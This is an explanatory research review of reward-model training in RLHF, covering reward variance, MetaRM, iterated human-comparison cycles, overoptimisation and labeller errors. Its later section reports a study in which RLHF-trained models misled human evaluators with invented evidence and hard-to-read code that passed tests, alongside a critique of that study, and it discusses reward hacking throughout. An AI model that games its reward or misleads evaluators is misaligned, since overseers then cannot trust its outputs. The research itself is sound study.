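Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (reward 0) a probability of 89%, a mediocre answer (reward 0.5) 10%, and an excellent answer (reward 1) 1%. The average reward is 0.06, so by the formula for logits, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.044 and the excellent answer's at 0.0094. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −0.1, below the bad one, it misranks one of the three pairs, but the mediocre answer's logit falls at a rate of 0.01 and the excellent answer's rises at the same rate. Shang and colleagues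 prove that without such an error, a policy can stay stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

They also prove that errors on answers the initial policy rarely writes have little effect. But the guarantee only covers answers whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so errors in a static reward model that matter little at first may matter later. All these proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. In experiments with language models, versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

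### The same reward model with different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so it changes during training even if the reward model doesn't. Suppose a reward model correctly scores a good answer 1 and a bad answer 0. If the policy writes each of them half the time, the variance is 0.25. Once it writes the good answer 99% of the time, the variance is 0.0099. The reward model can now improve this policy only a little more, but it could still improve another policy that writes both answers equally often.

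*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, and tests this with four public reward models. For Pythia-1B, a reward model built on Gemma 2 gave the largest gain in gold reward. For Llama-3.2-1B with supervised fine-tuning, the best was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, and for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, it was a reward model built on Llama 3.2. Some of these differences were small. High variance makes the policy move faster, but in a partly wrong direction if the reward model is inaccurate. The fourth reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for all three policies, and training with it increased the score it gave more than training with the others increased theirs. But it was the least accurate and never gave the largest gain in gold reward.

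### MetaRM

Reward variance can also shrink during a single training run. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this by sampling two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and subtracting one score from the other. The variance of these differences, which is twice the average reward variance, fell during PPO. By the end, the two answers in most pairs received nearly equal scores. The team concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish between the policy's answers.

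Their remedy, MetaRM, retrains the reward model on the original human comparisons with the help of new, unlabelled answers. The current policy writes $k$ answers to each prompt (five in the experiments), and their scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ give a measure of spread:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big).$$

At each training step, the method temporarily moves the reward model's weights in the direction that increases $J$, to $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J(\theta)$. It then computes the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on the old comparisons at $\theta'$ and applies that gradient to the original weights $\theta$. To a first approximation, the loss at the temporary weights is

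$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta).$$

The second term is lowest when spreading out the new scores also reduces the loss on the old comparisons. The method therefore favours learning distinctions from the old comparisons that also separate the new answers.

$J$ does not depend on which new answer is better. If the reward model scores the better answer 1.0 and the worse one 1.1, increasing $J$ widens the worse answer's lead. Only the old comparisons can correct the order, and they may contain nothing relevant to the new answers.

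Dou and colleagues alternated MetaRM with PPO for several rounds, using Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Human evaluators compared the resulting answers with those of the initial policy on 100 prompts per task. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
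| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

The best round also beat ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. The improvement over the first few rounds is too large to be chance, but with only 100 prompts, the decline in the last round could be. The wider spread is less clearly the cause of the improvement. The published comparisons don't include several rounds of PPO with an unmodified reward model, so additional training may account for some of it.

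*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an earlier account of the method, reports that in the fourth round on dialogue, the score kept rising while perplexity at first got worse. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. The paper concludes that the reward "may not be entirely reliable" in later rounds.

### A failing judge or equally good answers

A static reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so the narrowing of scores that Dou and colleagues observed must come from a change in the answers. The later answers may differ in quality in ways that the reward model misses, or they may have become about equally good, in which case nearly equal scores are correct. The reward model may also still rank the answers correctly but score them too close together.

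*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, a later version of the work by Dou and colleagues, contains some evidence that the answers had become more alike. Ordinary PPO raised the paper's measure of similarity in wording and meaning from 0.04 to 0.29 on helpfulness and from 0.06 to 0.36 on summaries. Similar answers should often get similar scores, so at least part of the narrowing of scores may be harmless. But the paper doesn't settle this, because it checks the reward model's accuracy only on the original validation data, where MetaRM did about as well as ordinary training. On the later policy's answers, it reports only that MetaRM spread the scores more widely, which would also happen if the order were wrong.

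The four public reward models allow a more direct comparison. The table shows each model's reward variance and on-policy accuracy for two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one with only supervised fine-tuning and the other Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Reward model | Variance, fine-tuned | Variance, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 0.261 | 71.6% | 73.1% |
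| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 0.323 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 0.299 | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 0.336 | 67.6% | 64.7% |

Score variance was roughly half as large for the instruction-tuned policy, yet accuracy rose slightly for three of the four reward models. With the 3-billion-parameter versions, variance also fell substantially, but accuracy dropped by only 2 to 3 points. Lower variance is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has stopped ranking answers correctly. The comparison is limited because the team normalised the scores separately for each policy and neither policy had trained against these reward models. Reward models can also lose nearly all their ability to rank a later policy's answers, as in *D2PO*, where accuracy was close to chance.

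To tell the possibilities apart, researchers could ask two people to compare each pair of the later policy's answers, then check how often they agree with each other and with the reward model. The score gaps could be equally small in all three of these made-up cases:

| What has happened | Two people agree | Reward model agrees with a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| The answers are about equally good | 51% | 54% |
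| The answers differ, but the reward model can't rank them | 75% | 51% |
| The answers differ, and the reward model ranks them correctly with compressed scores | 75% | 82% |

Agreement between people limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Suppose each person picks the better answer with the same probability on every pair. A perfect reward model would then match one person's choice only 57% of the time if people agree with each other on 51% of pairs, and 85% of the time if they agree on 75%. In experiments with a gold reward, researchers could instead track the variance of the gold reward alongside the variance of the reward model's scores. If both shrink together, the answers have become more alike in quality.

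Rescaling is enough when the scores are in the correct order but too close together, while a reward model that can't rank the answers needs better training. Neither remedy helps if the answers are equally good, because the signal then disappears "regardless of judge quality", so Kim and colleagues make the prompts harder. Before each pass over 4,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter judge compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt and adds a further requirement to the prompt if it finds them indistinguishable in quality.

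With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, this method averaged 52.0 on three instruction-following benchmarks. Training with fixed prompts and scoring criteria gave 50.5, and adapting only the criteria to the policy gave 51.0. The prompts the judge picked also had higher average scores and lower variance than the others, as one would expect if the policy already answered them well. However, the same model made the comparisons and gave the scores, so it could have missed the same differences in both.

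## Whether new comparisons restore the ranking

If a reward model can't rank the policy's latest answers, the obvious remedy is to ask people to compare those answers and retrain it on the results. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls this iterated RLHF and describes it as effective but expensive and slow. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes at least two answers to each prompt.
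2. Labellers choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, often together with the old ones.
4. They train a policy against the new reward model, starting either from the latest policy or from the initial one, then return to the first step.

In *D2PO*, updates of this kind kept the reward model's accuracy above chance, though mostly on small artificial tasks with exact labels. Reweighting old comparisons is an attempt to get the same benefit without the second step. Even with new labels, the reward model is always one round behind the policy, because the fourth step moves the policy away from the answers people have just compared. Iterated training therefore replaces one long run against a static reward model with several shorter runs.

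### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues ran this cycle for about five weeks, giving their crowdworkers a new policy roughly every week. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one experiment, they trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and used one of them to train a policy. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training, but later the score used for training rose above the other. The reward models were also less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell further as the threshold rose.

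Reward models' lower accuracy on good answers than on random ones has been attributed partly to a lack of good answers in the training data and partly to good answers being harder to tell apart. New comparisons directly address only the lack of data, so a reward model updated with them should still be less accurate on good answers.

In each round, the team trained the best policy it could, collected comparisons of that policy's answers, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

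Two policies with 52 billion parameters were trained with identical settings to test whether the new data made a difference. One policy's reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of the base model's answers. The other's learned from the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base model, best-of-n sampling and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

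Because the datasets were equally large, the improvement must come from which comparisons they contained. It doesn't necessarily come from the reinforcement learning policies, since another third of the mixture used best-of-n answers. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, in which case the later labels may have been more accurate. Crowdworkers' preferences between successive versions of the updated policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions, so the updates did not solve the problem completely.

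The team's harmlessness data shows that new comparisons also have to be based on the right question. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the *more* harmful of two, and the conversation continued from that answer. Some of the resulting policies responded to any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, which contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More comparisons of the same kind would have added little, so the team planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead.

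### Over a million comparisons for Llama 2

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a much larger version of the cycle at Meta. They collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of their chat model. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was.

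*Llama 2* reports gathering comparisons with the latest model before each new round of policy training, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it never sees the new answers. The paper cites earlier work for this claim but does not test it, so it is better evidence of what the developers believed than of how fast accuracy falls.

The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and combined them into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety. The table shows the ranking accuracy of the final helpfulness and safety reward models, each on its own test set.

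| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An overall accuracy of 63% is low for a reward model with so much relevant data, and the same helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Training on the right policy's answers doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because many of the pairs may be close in quality.

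The table also gives an idea of how far accuracy could fall, despite regular updates, just because the answers in each pair become closer in quality. Suppose 40% of helpfulness pairs are in the category with the clearest differences, and 30%, 20% and 10% are in the next three. Accuracy is then 70%. If the policy improves and the shares reverse, accuracy drops to 62%, although the reward model is as accurate as before within every category. The *Llama 2* team argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy.

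As the weekly batches accumulated, the team retrained reward models of several sizes. Accuracy generally rose with more data and larger models, and had not levelled off by the end. But these results don't separate the benefit of newer comparisons from the benefit of having more of them. The team also kept training the reward models on public comparisons of other models' answers. This did no visible harm, and the team thought it might help prevent reward hacking.

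### Four rounds with a gold reward

Human labels are too expensive for testing many versions of the cycle, so Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the labeller in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better one, and they trained a new reward model. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

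They varied three parts of the cycle:

| Choice | Options | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, an equal sample from every round, or all rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
| Reward function | Latest reward model, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference for small reward models |
| Starting policy | Latest policy, a mixture of old and new weights, or the initial policy | Initial policy |

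In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three ways of combining the comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy.

The run that used only the latest round of comparisons is the most informative. It had as many comparisons as the first round and the same starting policy, but the compared answers came from a policy already trained against a reward model. This is good evidence that a reward model withstands optimisation better if its training data includes the kind of answers that optimisation produces.

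Pooling all the comparisons worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the latest round's. Sampling equally from every round, with the total kept at 1,000, did only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore probably comes from the amount of data. Pooling also means training the reward models on 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000.

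The small datasets may exaggerate the benefit of iteration. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. If the same was true here, the first reward model was unusually easy to exploit, which left a lot of room for later rounds to improve on it. A developer who starts with 100,000 comparisons may gain less from each round.

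Combining the reward models from different rounds made little difference at 70 million parameters. At 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods performed nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

The choice of starting policy mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better reward model can't help much if the policy no longer writes any better answers for it to choose. They also tried starting each round from a mixture of weights,

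$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1},$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the new starting point moves towards the policy from the previous round. This improved steadily from round to round but could not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting from the initial policy avoids the problem, at the cost of throwing away what the policy has learned.

For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The gains probably shrank because the learned scores were already close to the gold reward, so each round had less to correct. The experiment can't rule out that the small models or the fixed length of training limited the gains.

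Wolf and colleagues judged the reward models by the gap between the average learned and gold scores and by the difference between the distributions of those scores. Neither measures ranking accuracy, since both would stay the same if the reward model swapped the scores of a good answer and a bad one. The rising gold reward is better evidence that the rankings improved, because a policy is unlikely to gain so consistently from a reward model that ranks its answers badly.

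### Why the cycle may not settle

Ideally, the cycle would reach a reward model that retraining no longer changes. Let $\pi[\theta]$ be the policy that results from training against the reward model with weights $\theta$. Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition from research on predictions that affect what they predict. A reward model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit for the answers of the policy it produces:

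$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\pi[\theta^*]}(\theta).$$

A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the loss is well-behaved and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that the second condition generally fails in RLHF, because a small change in the scores can change the policy a lot.

In the earlier made-up example, a reward model that counts errors and words learns from comparisons of short answers to add 0.02 points per word. Suppose the policy then writes answers of 250 to 350 words. If the developers retrain the reward model only on comparisons of those longer answers, it learns to subtract 0.02 points per word, and the next policy writes short answers again. This cycle can continue forever, even though each reward model ranks its own training pairs perfectly.

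Training the reward model on both sets of comparisons would stop the swings. If the model has only a single weight for length, that weight would settle near zero and the model would ignore length. A model that can favor longer answers up to some length and shorter ones beyond it would learn that the best length is between 150 and 250 words, and another round of comparisons at about that length would narrow the range. New comparisons are most useful when the reward model is also trained on the old ones and is flexible enough to fit both.

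### Retraining without new human labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrain the reward model on the policy's own answers without having people label them. They first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then use the policy's answers to train a second reward model, and use that model to train a second policy, starting from the initial policy.

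One version of the method generates artificial comparisons. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a program groups the answers that have the same meaning. If the largest group contains too small a share of the ten, the method skips the prompt. Otherwise, the preferred answer is the one in that group with the highest reward-model score, and the rejected answer is a random one from another group.

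These labels are somewhat informative, because a policy's most frequent answer to a factual question is often its most accurate. They can teach the reward model to recognise that answer in the policy's current style. But they can't correct a mistake that the policy makes most of the time. If seven of ten answers give the same wrong date, the method labels the wrong date as better. The method also helps little with comparing two essays that say different things equally well, or with judging an unusual answer that is better than the common one.

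The other version trains the reward model on the original human comparisons and adds a term to the loss instead of creating new comparisons. The term makes the model's internal features for two of the policy's answers to the same prompt more alike, which is meant to preserve what matters for the task and discard superficial detail. But the two answers may also differ in quality, and only the human comparisons train the reward model to keep that difference.

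The table shows how often judges preferred each policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. All the policies have 7 billion parameters. The judges and training labels are simulated in the first column and human in the second.

| Training | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Retrained with similar features | 49.1% | 56.5% |
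| Retrained with artificial comparisons | 50.2% | 57.4% |

Artificial comparisons raised the win rate by 3.4 points with simulated judges and 2.3 with people. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so neither gain is conclusive on its own, although two smaller benchmarks also showed gains. The results for ordinary PPO come from an earlier paper, so differences in the training runs may account for part of the gains. Lang and colleagues do not compare their method with collecting the same number of new human labels, a comparison that would show how much the artificial labels leave out.

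### A reward model that works for only one policy

Another risk of updating a reward model alongside a policy is that the reward model may learn just enough to guide that policy from its current behavior, and fail to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this on simple simulated tasks in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a second policy from scratch.

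In one task, the policy controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of them, so that its total training ranged from 1 million steps to 8 million. More training improved the first policy, but the second policy did worse. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons were between good runs. They suggest that the reward model had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which a policy starting from scratch has to go through.

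In another task, the policy had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. The first policy rarely left, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside. A single reward model sometimes gave spuriously high scores there, and many of the new policies earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the spurious scores mostly cancelled out, and every new policy did at least as well as the first. Averaging made almost no difference to the first policy, which had not exposed the errors because it rarely went outside.

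The failures are less common in some other settings. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers trained new policies on reward functions they had corrected with feedback. This worked well overall, and longer training even improved the result in a pandemic policy simulation. In a glucose monitoring simulation, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than they had used while correcting the reward. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the correction stage.

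Language models differ from these policies because even the initial model writes sensible answers, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the reward model. Wolf and colleagues restarted from the initial policy in every round, and the policy still improved when the reward model was trained only on comparisons of the latest answers. Pooling may have helped partly because it kept comparisons of the initial policy's answers. Still, a reward model's high accuracy on one policy's answers is not enough reason to reuse it for another policy or a much longer run.

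### When labellers can't tell the answers apart

People make mistakes when they compare answers, unlike a gold model, whose labels are correct by definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions the concern that a policy may learn to exploit these mistakes. The next reward model would then learn them from the new comparisons.

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions. In the first, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage. In the second, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

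The table shows how often people judged wrongly, and how often they accepted an answer that was in fact wrong.

| Task and training reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
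| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, but accuracy barely improved. The trained policies defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these numbers. They found major bugs in the original paper's code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The table is therefore best read as an example of what can happen under a badly flawed reward,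 not as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

A short calculation shows how much such errors would matter for new comparisons. Suppose a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. A labeller judges each separately, accepting the correct one with probability $t$ and the incorrect one with probability $f$. If the labeller accepts only one, that answer wins, and otherwise the labeller guesses. The label is then right with probability

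$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}.$$

If $t$ is 80% and $f$ rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, as in the programming task, the share of correct labels falls from 75% to 66%. More labels can make up for this if the errors are independent. With 11 labellers who are each right 66% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if they all miss the same hidden bug, adding labellers doesn't help. If $f$ is higher than $t$, most labels favour the wrong answer, so each round of new comparisons makes the ranking worse.

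A reward model trained on new comparisons can become better at predicting crowdworkers' choices without becoming better at recognising accurate answers. For example, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The crowdworkers also agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

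One response is to help the labellers. Wen and colleagues list several ways a language model could do this, including breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and debating it with another model. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

Developers can also replace the human labellers. For mathematics and programming, an answer key or tests can supply exact labels for each new policy's answers, and Cui and colleagues used such labels to keep their reward models up to date. For general chat, DeepSeek had another language model judge each pair four times. Repeated judgements reduce random errors, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the new reward model learns it, just as it would learn a consistent human mistake.
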